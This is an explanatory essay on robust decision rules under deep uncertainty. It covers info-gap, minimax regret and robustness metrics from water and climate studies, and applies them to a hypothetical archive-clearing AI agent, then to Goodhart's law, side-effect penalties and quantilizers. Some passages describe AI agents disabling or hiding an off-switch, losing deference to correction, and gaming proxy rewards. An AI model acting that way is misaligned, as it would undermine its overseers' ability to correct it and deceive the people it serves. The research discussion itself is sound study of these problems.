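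Some users have responded by relying on a better estimate. According to Sniedovich's *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, Rout and colleagues say that the estimate must be reasonable, while Hall and Harvey, and Hine and Hall, add assumptions about which errors are more likely. *An info-gap approach to the reliability of reservoir supplies* (Hall, Murgatroyd and Ben-Haim, 2024) starts from a probability distribution for river inflows estimated from data, then allows for unlimited error in it. These are sensible ways to use the method, but it offers less to people who have only a guess when the result depends on a good estimate.

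Sniedovich's objection therefore holds when the estimate is a guess and the analyst doesn't know how far off it may be. It is much weaker when the estimate rests on good evidence, or when the sets reach the limit of what is possible. In the Sea of Galilee study, inflow cannot fall below zero, which is presumably why none of the policies has a robustness above 434 million cubic metres. If so, a manager with 1,100 million shekels and the robust policy is covered against every possible drought in the model. A manager with 400 million shekels is covered only for shortfalls of up to 225 million cubic metres, and has to judge whether a larger one is likely enough to worry about.

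The archive agent is in a weaker position because its 0.6 for G1 may reflect only its initial assumptions, and choosing G1 as the estimate gives those assumptions even more influence. The designer could repeat the analysis from every candidate goal, as in the table above, but she would need a rule for combining recommendations that disagree. This is much the same problem as choosing an action under several candidate goals.

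## What happens when the methods are run on the same problem

The decision rules gave different recommendations for the archive, and info-gap analysis gave a different one when the starting estimate changed. Several research teams have looked for such differences in real planning problems by applying two or more methods to the same case. These comparisons show how much a recommendation depends on the method, but they cannot show which recommendation was right, because the futures in question have not happened yet and each method tends to do best by its own measure.

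### Info-gap against its rivals

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared info-gap with RDM. Jim Hall had written in favour of info-gap, and Robert Lempert had helped develop RDM. The team evaluated paths for greenhouse gas emissions with a modified version of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. In this version, a major system of Atlantic currents can collapse, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide passes an unknown threshold. Decision makers may learn more about the threshold over time.

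The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations. Hall and colleagues note that the methods differ in the order of their steps, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of imprecise probabilities. In their view, both methods summarise trade-offs for people to judge, and neither strictly ranks the options.

Sniedovich reviewed a draft and objected that Ben-Haim's books plainly tell readers to choose the most robust option. He also pointed out that the study had only four emission paths and 2,662 futures, which give 10,648 results. A computer could check all of them, so he saw no reason to examine only the futures near an estimate. The second objection also applies to an agent with a finite sample of reward functions. Once it has scored every action under every sampled reward function, it gains nothing by ignoring those furthest from the most likely one.

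In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller had used the same modified model to compare expected utility with two rules that give more weight to the worst cases. The more robust strategies invested more in near-term emissions cuts.

In 2013, Matrosov, Woods and Harou applied info-gap and RDM to planning London's water supply, and the two methods selected different plans as best. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) cite that result in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* and compare info-gap with robust optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for plans that cost little and succeed in many futures.

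They studied Sussex North, a water-stressed area in south-east England. Each plan specified which new water sources to build over 50 years, and when. The researchers combined 72 sequences of river flow with four projections of demand to make 288 futures. A plan succeeded in a future if its shortages, scored on a single measure of frequency and size, were no worse than those of the previous 50 years.

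Both methods scored a plan by the share of the 288 futures in which it succeeded, but they counted the successes differently. Robust optimisation tested every future. The info-gap analysis ranked the futures by severity, started in the middle and moved outward through neighbouring futures until every route ended in failure, counting only the successes it reached.

The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness, and the first £60 million of spending achieved only about 2% robustness. Roach and colleagues attribute this to a "blocking" effect. They ranked the river flow sequences by how much trouble each would cause the existing system. A plan that adds water slowly may fail in a fairly mild sequence with an early drought, yet succeed in a harsher one with a late drought. If the mild sequence comes first in the ranking, the analysis stops there, and the plan's success in the harsher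 one doesn't count towards its robustness.

The info-gap plans often began with a large reservoir costing £47.8 million, while the robust optimisation plans more often began with a £36.7 million scheme for reusing treated wastewater and added smaller sources later.

Part of the difference in cost comes from how the two methods count successes. Info-gap's count can miss successes but never add any, so a plan that reaches 80% by that count reaches at least 80% by the full count. Given the same list of plans, the full count therefore never requires a more expensive plan for the same score. This makes the higher cost of the info-gap plans weak evidence that they offer poor value. The lists also differed, because the info-gap analysis used 28,000 randomly generated plans while robust optimisation evolved its own. Roach and colleagues think this mattered less than they had expected.

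They also tested Sniedovich's complaint about the starting estimate by repeating the info-gap analysis from a harsher and a milder future. The recommended plans barely changed, least of all those with high robustness, because a plan that succeeds in almost every future also succeeds in all three starting ones. In the archive, the starting estimate also made no difference at a threshold of 2, because "wait" meets that threshold under every goal.

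Both methods recommended adding more water sooner than the local company, Southern Water, planned to. This may be more useful to the company than the methods' differences, although Roach and colleagues acknowledge that their longer planning period could partly explain the agreement.

An agent would find blocking hard to avoid, because candidate goals have no natural order of severity. G3 is much worse than G1 if judged by the results of "bold", but equally good if judged by the results of "wait".

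### Changing the definition of robustness

Comparing whole methods doesn't show which of their differences matter. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, separated four choices: how analysts generate plans, how they sample futures, how they measure robustness, and how they identify the most important uncertainties. When they varied these choices in a study of urban water supply in North Carolina's Research Triangle, the selected plans changed substantially.

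Herman and colleagues recommend searching for plans by computer instead of listing them in advance, and using analysis to find which uncertainties are important instead of assuming they are already known. They also favour a satisficing measure with several requirements that analysts draw up carefully with the people affected. This last recommendation depends partly on a judgment about whose requirements should count. The case can show that a satisficing measure lets people state what they need, but not that the resulting plan will serve them better than one with low regret.

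The result can depend on whether analysts make robustness one of the aims of the computer search, or find efficient plans first and check their robustness afterwards. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Sangiorgio and Castelletti (2025) studied two real water systems and found that this choice can matter a great deal when the scenarios cover a wide range of futures. How much it matters also depends on the measure of robustness.

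Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, used five measures of robustness in turn to design an adaptive policy for moving Europe towards more sustainable energy. The choice of measure affected when and how the policy should adapt. They found it most informative to report a policy's average result and the spread of its results separately, because a single score hides the trade-off between them.

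In the archive example, the standard deviation under the agent's reward posterior is 5.9 for "bold", 1.8 for "hedge" and 0 for "wait". Moving from "bold" to "hedge" removes more than two-thirds of the spread and lowers average value by 1 point. Moving from "hedge" to "wait" removes the rest but lowers average value by another 3.8 points. Someone could reasonably choose "hedge" from these figures without agreeing on a formula that combines average value and spread.

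### Three choices inside every measure

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, offer an explanation of why measures disagree. They divide the calculation of any measure into three choices:

1. Which value to use for each future: the result itself, its regret, or whether it passes a threshold.
2. Which futures count: all of them, a subset, or a single one such as the worst.
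3. How to combine the values that remain, for example by averaging them or measuring their spread.

Minimax regret, for instance, keeps only the largest regret, so it has nothing left to combine.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the first choice to the problem. A threshold suits a city that must not run out of water. Regret suits a planner who also worries about paying for infrastructure that nobody will need, and plain results suit one who wants the greatest ecological benefit from a fixed budget. The second choice should depend on how serious a failure would be and how much risk the decision maker will accept.

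They expected two measures to agree more often when their three choices were similar, and when one option beat another consistently across the futures. They tested this in three cases:

- In Adelaide, Australia, they compared 72 plans for new water sources, such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks, in 125 futures. The result of interest was the share of years in which supply met demand.
- At Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 policies for releasing water in 28 climate scenarios. Keeping the lake high helps farmers in summer but raises the risk of flooding, so they assessed irrigation and flooding separately.
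- On the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, they compared 11 long-term flood plans in 3,000 futures, looking at damage and casualties.

The table below gives the percentage of option pairs that two measures ranked in the same order. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on about half the pairs. "Undesirable deviations" adds up how far an option's worse results fall below its own median, and "peakedness" describes the shape of the distribution of results.

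| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal-weight average | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |
| Maximin and peakedness | 8 | 50 | 23 | 38 | 47 |

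Maximin did badly in Adelaide because many plans failed in every year of their worst future. These plans all scored zero, so maximin ranked them equally. Maximin training has the same weakness, as in the mazes where no policy could reach the cheese.

The 6% for irrigation at Lake Como has a different cause. The climate projections all show less water in summer, but the timing varies, and the release policies perform unevenly as a result. Unlike most of the other measures, the undesirable deviations measure is sensitive to this unevenness. It also doesn't account for how good an option is overall. In the archive, "bold" has a total deviation of 16, "hedge" 4 and "wait" 0, and "wait" would still have the best score if it were worth −50 under every goal.

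Among measures a designer might plausibly use for an agent, the first two choices caused most of the disagreement. McPhail and colleagues conclude that the third choice, how to combine the values, had the most influence on agreement, but most of the low percentages involve peakedness or a similar measure of skewness, and neither is meant to capture how good the results are. An average and an average adjusted for variance also combine values differently, yet they agreed on at least 95% of pairs in every case. McPhail and colleagues did not test satisficing, and they excluded info-gap as too local for deep uncertainty.

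The high agreement between averaging and minimax regret does not guarantee that they pick the same winner. The 72 plans for Adelaide form 2,556 pairs, so with 95% agreement the two methods still rank about 128 pairs differently. More importantly, the agreement probably depends on how consistently some plans beat others across the futures. A large reservoir supplies more water than a small one in almost any climate, but a change of goal can turn the best action into the worst, as G3 does to "bold". In the archive, expected value and minimax regret agree on only one of the three pairs, and expected value and maximin agree on none.

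### Regret and averaging in a hundred climate models

Climate economists usually deal with deep uncertainty by changing a model or an assumption and checking whether the conclusion holds, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025). Rennels, Errickson and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026). They combined published assumptions about society, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 models. They found the best emissions path for each model, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models.

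Three rules gave these results:

| Rule | Net emissions reach zero | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 2050 | rapid removal of carbon dioxide from the air |
| Lowest mean regret | 2050 | removal begins several decades later |
| Highest mean welfare, with equal weights | nearly 30 years later | not compared |

Under the minimax-regret path, peak warming averaged 2.2°C across the models and never exceeded 2.6°C. Across all combinations of path and model, it averaged 2.6°C and reached 5°C. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about 15 times as high. The highest regrets came mainly from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth.

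Rennels and colleagues conclude that replacing expected welfare with regret aversion favours faster cuts. Their minimax result supports this, but their result for mean regret is puzzling. A path's mean regret is the average of the best achievable values, which is the same for every path, minus the path's own average value. So with the same weights, units and list of paths, the path with the lowest mean regret must also have the highest mean welfare. In the archive, the mean regrets under the reward posterior are 1.2 for "bold", 2.2 for "hedge" and 6.0 for "wait", which is the same ranking as expected value gives.

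The gap of nearly 30 years must come from something other than regret itself. It may come from the options considered, since the researchers used the mean-regret rule to choose among the 100 existing paths but optimised the equal-weight path separately. It may also come from the units, if converting welfare to regret gave some models more influence than others.

### Where the rules for AI fit

The three choices of McPhail and colleagues describe most of the rules for AI equally well, with candidate goals in place of futures.

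| Rule | Value used | Goals that count | How the values combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | result | all | average, weighted by probability |
| Maximin, or the minimum of an ensemble | result | the worst | nothing to combine |
| Minimax regret | regret | the one with the largest regret | nothing to combine |
| Tail average | result | the worst share of the posterior | weighted average |
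| BROIL, relative form | difference from the demonstrator | all, with extra weight on the worst share | weighted average |
| Variance rule for an ensemble | result | all | average minus a penalty for spread |
| Satisficing | pass or fail | all | count |

This layout can help a designer see why two methods give different results. Maximin and minimax regret both score an action by its single worst case, so when maximin selects "wait" and minimax regret selects "hedge", the difference is whether a missed gain counts as a loss. The manager can answer that question without knowing decision theory, for example by saying whether she would be annoyed to come back to a disk that was still nearly full.

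Some methods do not fit this comparison. In the step-by-step form of inverse reward design, the worst goal can change at every state, so the agent has no fixed set of goals for the whole plan. The penalty for unfamiliar answers needs only one reward model, so there is no set of goals to choose from.

The scheme also assumes that the results are already in comparable units. This caused no difficulty at Lake Como, where McPhail and colleagues measured irrigation on the same scale in every climate and never added it to flooding. An agent with several candidate goals has to put their results on a common scale before it can use the scheme.

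The scheme also takes the list of futures as given. McPhail and colleagues later developed a guidance framework and software called RAPID to help analysts choose the scenarios and the measure together. The list mattered in the climate example because much of the case for rapid cuts came from including models in which warming permanently slows growth. For an agent, the equivalent decision is whether to include a goal like G3 in the table.

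## Choosing the set of candidate goals

Every cautious rule protects the manager only from actions that are bad under the goals in its table. The archive agent has used the same three goals so far, but the manager's behaviour did not determine that there should be three. Whoever writes the list of goals can determine which action the agent chooses before it applies any rule.

### Adding and repeating goals

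Suppose the manager may be expecting an audit. Under a fourth goal, G4, she wants files left in their original form. "Hedge" treats a scan as replaceable if a converted copy exists, so it deletes originals all over the archive. "Bold" removes fewer files, mostly videos that no auditor would ask for. Under G4, "bold" is worth 0, "hedge" −6 and "wait" 3. The regrets become:

| Action | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | Largest |
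|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bold" | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| "hedge" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| "wait" | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Minimax regret now chooses "wait" instead of "hedge", and would do so however improbable G4 was. An average with equal weights also moves from "hedge" to "wait", which scores 2.25 against 1.75. An average over the reward posterior is much less sensitive to G4. If G4 takes its probability proportionally from the other three goals, "bold" stays first until G4 is about 62% likely.

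A list can also contain one goal twice, for example as "keep the letters" and "keep the correspondence". Copies don't affect maximin or minimax regret, because a copy leaves each action's worst case unchanged. They can change the result of rules that average or count goals with equal weights. If the original table lists G1 four times, "bold" overtakes "hedge" on the equal-weight average, 6.0 to 5.7. With all four goals listed once and a satisficing threshold of 3, "bold" and "hedge" each pass under two goals and "wait" passes under one. If G4 is listed three times, "wait" comes first.

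When a candidate goal appears more than once, dividing its probability among the copies keeps the duplication from affecting averages. Members of a reward model ensemble usually have no probabilities to divide, and members that share an error are nearly copies of each other.

### Ways of drawing up the list

The widest approach is to admit every reward function that fits the evidence, as Lazzati and Metelli do with their feasible set. The true goal is then on the list, if it is a reward function and the designer has interpreted the evidence correctly. But the list also contains many other reward functions, including one that gives every outcome zero, which fits any behaviour because every policy is optimal for it. If the designer assumes nothing about how well people choose, the list also includes the reverse of each goal, paired with a person who always picks the worst action. Adding the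 reverses of G1, G2 and G3 to the original table makes every action's equal-weight average exactly zero. The largest regrets are then 12 for "bold", 11 for "hedge" and 12 for "wait", so they barely distinguish the actions.

A designer can shorten the list by adding goals, most likely first, until their probabilities add up to a fixed share. Some pessimistic agents apply the same cut-off to models of the world. With a share of 90%, the archive agent keeps G1 and G2 and drops G3. Maximin and minimax regret, the most cautious rules, then both choose "bold", as plain averaging does. With a share of 95%, the agent also keeps G3, so maximin chooses "wait" again and minimax regret chooses "hedge" again.

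The cut-off also depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. Suppose she splits G1 into ten slightly different versions, each with a probability of 0.06. G3, at 0.1, is now more likely than any of them and enters the 90% list, even though her beliefs about the letters haven't changed.

Another option is a floor, a minimum probability that no listed goal may fall below. If the floor is 20%, G3 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and expected value favours "hedge" over "bold" by 5.3 to 4.9. The floor stops a run of misleading evidence from eliminating a goal, but it also stops good evidence from doing so. The manager could throw out twenty boxes of letters and say she doesn't miss them, and the agent would still give G3 20%. Over a long series of decisions, it would keep giving up value on the other goals to protect G3. With five goals, a 20% floor uses all the available probability, so the agent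 can't learn anything. A goal that is listed twice also gets two floors.

The designer can also sample goals from the posterior, as in inverse reward design, but a small sample may miss an unlikely goal.

#### Goals written by people

The people affected can instead write the goals themselves. Planners who disagree about how to turn an aim into a formula sometimes use several versions, or "framings", at once. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Rival framings* on the four largest reservoirs of Vietnam's Red River. Keeping the reservoirs full produces more electricity but leaves less room to catch a flood before it reaches Hanoi, where the dikes are 13.4 metres high.

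The team optimised the reservoirs under four framings. Two of them were meant to be cautious:

- "Worst case" simulated 50 periods of 20 years, averaged the flood damage within each period, and minimised the highest of the 50 averages. It penalised high water very steeply.
- "Worst first percentile" simulated 1,000 single years, took the highest water level in each, and minimised the level that only one year in a hundred would exceed. It also required that level to stay below the top of the dikes.

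Several of the worst-case policies failed to protect Hanoi from the flood expected once in a hundred years. Averaging over 20 years allowed dry years to offset a disastrous one, so the policies kept the reservoirs fuller and produced more electricity. The results were also unstable. When the team tested the policies on 100 times as many simulations, flood damage was much higher, and some policies that had looked poor now looked good. The percentile policies protected against the hundred-year flood in both tests but produced somewhat less electricity.

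Quinn and colleagues found the problem by scoring each framing's policies on the measures used by all the others. A worst-case policy would have seemed acceptable if judged only by its own formula. *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2016) likewise reports that whether policies still perform well on new data depends at least as much on how analysts formulate the objectives as on how well they optimise.

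The manager and the records office could likewise each write down what "keep whatever is irreplaceable" means and use that definition to score the other's preferred plan. This check can reveal a flaw only if at least one framing measures it. If nobody involved has thought of the audit, "hedge" will pass under every framing.

### When the true goal is missing

With three goals in the table, minimax regret guarantees that "hedge" gives up at most 3. But if the manager's goal is G4, which is not in the table, "hedge" gives up 9 and is the worst of the three actions. The agent could not learn this from the table, because the guarantee covers only the goals in it. More observation doesn't help either, since Bayesian updating can only move probability among goals already in the table.

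Leaving a goal out of the candidate set can also make an agent less willing to accept correction. A robot may defer to people because it is unsure what they want. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites Ryan Carey's 2018 demonstration that this deference depends on the robot having the right family of reward functions. With the wrong family, the robot may become confident in a wrong goal and have no reason to defer.

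It is easy to leave out the true goal, because inferring a goal from behaviour requires a model of how people make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that the usual model treats these errors as random, whereas real errors are systematic. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and respond to how a choice is worded. A designer can add known biases to the model, but any bias she misses will distort the inferred goal. She could instead try to learn the biases together with the goal, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity alone does not identify the right combination of the two.

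People nevertheless infer each other's goals fairly well. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that people may have built-in assumptions that designers could copy, for example that regret is a sign of a mistake, or that people's words and actions should mostly agree. If the manager curses after deleting the signed lease, the first assumption implies that she wanted to keep it. These assumptions help narrow the list of candidate goals only to the extent that they are true of her.

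Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that every goal can be written as a reward function. A reward that depends only on the current state can't express a preference about the order of events, such as clearing the archive only after the auditors have left, unless the state records whether they have left. Scoring each outcome with a single number also implies that the manager can compare any two outcomes. She may have no settled view on how many gigabytes a letter is worth, and may form one only when asked. In that case, even an unlimited list of reward functions would not contain her goal.

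The list need not contain the true goal. A commenter on the essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that it is enough if each action the true goal would veto is also vetoed by at least one goal on the list. G3 would stand in for a goal about family photographs, because both veto "bold". But the first three goals could not stand in for G4, because none of them vetoes "hedge". This approach also requires a rule that lets a single goal veto an action, and averaging does not.

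### When the list is too long

Adding goals until the set covers every objection leads to the opposite failure, an agent that rarely acts. With waiting as the reference point, a maximin agent takes an action only if it does at least as well as waiting under every goal. Adding a goal can therefore rule out actions but never restore one. If a useful action has a 5% chance of doing worse than waiting under any given goal, independently of the others, it passes this test about 60% of the time with 10 goals and about 0.6% of the time with 100. Goals that fit the same evidence tend to overlap, so in practice the chance of passing would fall more slowly, but it would still fall. If the set includes the reverse of every goal in it, the agent can act only when the action and waiting score equally under all of them.

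Inaction isn't always safe. For example, a disk may fill up overnight. Every option may then be unacceptable under at least one candidate goal. In that case, a worst-case rule chooses by comparing losses on scales that the designer set.

The designer can shorten the list by removing implausible goals, but risks removing the true one. A rule that uses probabilities makes this tradeoff less severe, because the designer can keep an implausible goal and give it little weight. It is a separate, disputed question whether the weighted average of the goals is then safe to pursue.

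### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, was originally the claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). AI researchers apply it to proxies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) takes the law to predict that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point worsens performance on the true objective.

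Stuart Armstrong, the researcher behind the result on biases, had argued that an agent can avoid this by representing its uncertainty about the goal properly. Abram Demski disagreed in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He questions why an average of many slightly wrong goals would be safe to optimise if a single slightly wrong goal is dangerous. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation before it fails, but it is still slightly wrong. Averaging gives the agent some reason to avoid a result that is terrible under one goal, but Demski considers this reason weak because moderate gains under many other goals can outweigh the loss, as they do when the archive agent chooses "bold".

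An agent that maximizes the probability-weighted average of value across candidate goals can ignore the true goal even when it gives that goal a substantial probability. The probability sets the rate at which the agent trades the true goal against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the outcome. Suppose every goal's values run from 0 to 1, and the true goal has probability w. One action is worth 1 under the true goal and 0 under all the others, and a second action is the reverse. Their averages are w and 1 − w, so whenever w is below one half, the agent chooses the second action, which is worth 0 under the true goal.

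Above a half, the true goal has some protection. The best action for it scores at least w, so whatever the agent chooses must also score at least w. An action worth v under the true goal can score at most wv + (1 − w), which gives

v ≥ (2w − 1) / w

If w is 0.6, the agent must achieve at least a third of the true goal's maximum. Few value learners could expect to assign any single reward function a probability above a half.

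#### Replies to Demski

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter agrees that the list must include the true goal, and proposes to guarantee this by defining human preferences as the output of a fixed procedure for interpreting evidence. Whatever the procedure produces is then correct by definition. The difficulty then lies in choosing the procedure, and someone still has to make its range of possible outputs wide enough.

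One objection in the same reply is that the limit of one half assumes a goal whose value changes steadily with resources. The value humans place on an outcome may instead fall steeply when something essential disappears. An agent that knows this will rarely sacrifice the essential thing. In the archive, a steep enough loss under G3 would stop even the averaging agent from choosing "bold". The objection is sound if the designer knows which losses are steep. Demski agrees that such information helps, but it would not have helped with lava that nobody had considered.

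Demski's critics also point out that all the likely goals fit the same evidence, so a plan that does well on average should do well under most of them. He answers that this holds mainly for familiar plans. A strong search also covers unfamiliar plans, whose values differ across the goals, and it may find one with an extremely high value under some goals and a very low value under others. The high values can give that plan the best average, even though the list includes goals under which it does badly. An agent could ask a person about such plans, but at some point further questions would not be worth asking, and it would then maximise the average under its remaining uncertainty.

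He mentions one alternative to the average, which is to multiply the values after raising each to the power of its probability:

V₁(a)^p₁ · V₂(a)^p₂ · … · Vₙ(a)^pₙ

A value of zero under any goal makes the whole product zero, so the agent never sacrifices one goal completely. If the best archive action for each of the original three goals is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, "hedge" scores 0.69 and the other two actions score zero. But these scores depend on where each goal's zero is set, and adding the wasteful "overwrite" option would move the zero for G3. Demski expects the product to have problems of its own.

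*AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, accepts that maximising the average would be the best possible policy for an agent whose beliefs captured all the available information about its goal. But it doubts that any real agent could have such beliefs, because good prior probabilities are hard to specify, exact calculation may be impossible, and strong optimisation leads to the actions on which designers have the least data. Demski's argument therefore allows for averaging in principle, but it gives a reason not to trust an average more as the agent searches harder, unless the list of candidate goals and their probabilities have also become more accurate.

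### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

If nobody can be sure of listing the true goal, an agent might try to keep that goal achievable without knowing what it is. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a method for this called attainable utility preservation. The agent pursues a main goal but pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

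R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the main reward function and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal optimally. Dividing by the total for doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units of reward, as long as all the auxiliary rewards use the same units.

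The agent uses the auxiliary goals to measure what it could still do after an action, not as candidates for what the manager wants. Suppose the main goal is G1, and "bold" changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals by 60%, "hedge" by 10% and "wait" not at all. The agent chooses "bold" if λ is below 6, "hedge" if λ is between 6 and 50, and "wait" if λ is above 50.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off could do far more for almost any goal by preventing it, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from hiding the switch. The penalty also depends on which version of doing nothing the agent's actions are compared with. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. When they compared the result with a world where the agent had never acted, it saved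 the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented this.

Tests of the method used five small grids, each with one tempting side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. An agent that used the method and planned several steps ahead got the best outcome in all five grids, while an ordinary agent did so in two. Without planning, the method failed the off-switch test because the effect of disabling the switch appeared too late. The method used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, though as few as five were enough in the crate test, and the true goal didn't have to be among them.

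Random goals can be used to detect side effects even though none of them is to avoid them, probably because the values achievable under different goals rise and fall together. For example, a crate stuck in a corner makes any goal that involves crates or the space around them harder to achieve.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can disturb living patterns just by approaching them. Their single auxiliary goal came from a network that had learned, during random exploration, to compress each view of the game into one number. In four tasks, the penalty reduced side effects to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of their level without it. The agent with the penalty earned more reward than the agent without it in the first two tasks, less in the third and about the same in the fourth.

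The choice of auxiliary goal still mattered, since a random combination of screen features reduced side effects only slightly in three of the four tasks. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not reproduce the earlier pattern of more goals leading to fewer side effects. As the researchers raised the penalty, the agent became more cautious and finally stopped moving, so the method can lead to the same inaction as an overlong list of candidate goals.

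The method also assumes that doing nothing is acceptable and that harmful actions change what the agent can do. If the archive agent emailed the manager's private letters to a colleague, it could still pursue nearly every goal afterwards, so the penalty might be small. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ. They propose raising λ after each observed failure and lowering it after each success.

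### Quantilizers: limiting the search itself

A quantilizer uses a single proxy reward instead of a list of candidate goals. It also uses a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top share q of the base distribution. At q = 100% it imitates the trusted source, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the source might take. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea, as described in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015).

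No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, D the base distribution and Q the quantilizer's choice, then

E_Q[c(a)] ≤ (1/q) · E_D[c(a)]

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of a trusted source's actions has at most ten times the source's expected hidden harm. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

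Suppose office staff who clear archives choose "bold" 5% of the time, "hedge" 65% and "wait" 30%, and the proxy is G1. With q at 50%, the agent chooses "bold" 10% of the time and "hedge" otherwise. With q at 10%, it chooses "bold" half the time, while a maximiser would always choose "bold". The limit is reassuring only if staff very rarely choose bad actions. If staff destroyed the letters in one clearance in 10,000, the agent with q at 10% would destroy them in at most one in 1,000.

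*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar rule to an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and its average regret is close to zero if few states show false rewards. If 1% of states do, the best threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

#### The goals hidden in the guarantee

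Although a quantilizer doesn't consult a list of goals, its advantage over other methods depends on which hidden goals are possible. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything it leaves out. He assumes that the demonstrations lose at most k through I on average. The best strategy then depends on the range of I:

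| What the proxy may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| unlimited losses but only limited gains | quantilizing |
| limited losses but unlimited gains | maximising the proxy or imitating |
| unlimited losses and unlimited gains | imitating |

When I is never positive, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least E_Q[U] − k/q. This guarantee fails if hidden gains can be unlimited, because rare, enormous hidden benefits in the demonstrations might cancel out equally large hidden losses. The average k would look harmless, but a quantilizer could keep the losses and drop the benefits. *When to use quantilization* argues that a fully general autonomous agent may face such stakes, so only imitation would be safe for it. A narrow task such as clearing an archive fits the first row better, since the manager is unlikely to gain anything enormous that the proxy missed.

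Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an agent that maximised the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q at 1% also clearly did better than simple imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

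Setting q is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering it will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. The bound also doesn't carry over neatly to a series of choices, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent makes ten separate choices with q at 10%, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was among the staff. Treating the whole clearance as a single choice brings the limit back down to ten times, but the designer then needs a base distribution over complete clearances, and few offices have records of enough clearances.

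## Asking, waiting and adapting

The agent has so far chosen an action using only what it already believes. It could also ask the office manager before deleting anything, just as planners can delay large steps until they know more. Asking and waiting both have downsides, and the decision rules differ on how large a downside is acceptable.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose asking the manager a question lowers the payoff by c, to account for her time and the delay, and she correctly tells the agent which goal is hers. The agent then takes the best action for that goal, so asking is worth 10 − c under G1, 6 − c under G2 and 2 − c under G3.

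| Rule | Best score without asking | Score with asking | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 6.8 ("bold") | 8 − c | 1.2 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 3 ("hedge") | c | 3 |
| Tail average, worst 40% | 4 ("hedge") | 5 − c | 1 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 2 ("wait") | 2 − c | 0 |
| Maximin | 2 ("wait") | 2 − c | 0 |

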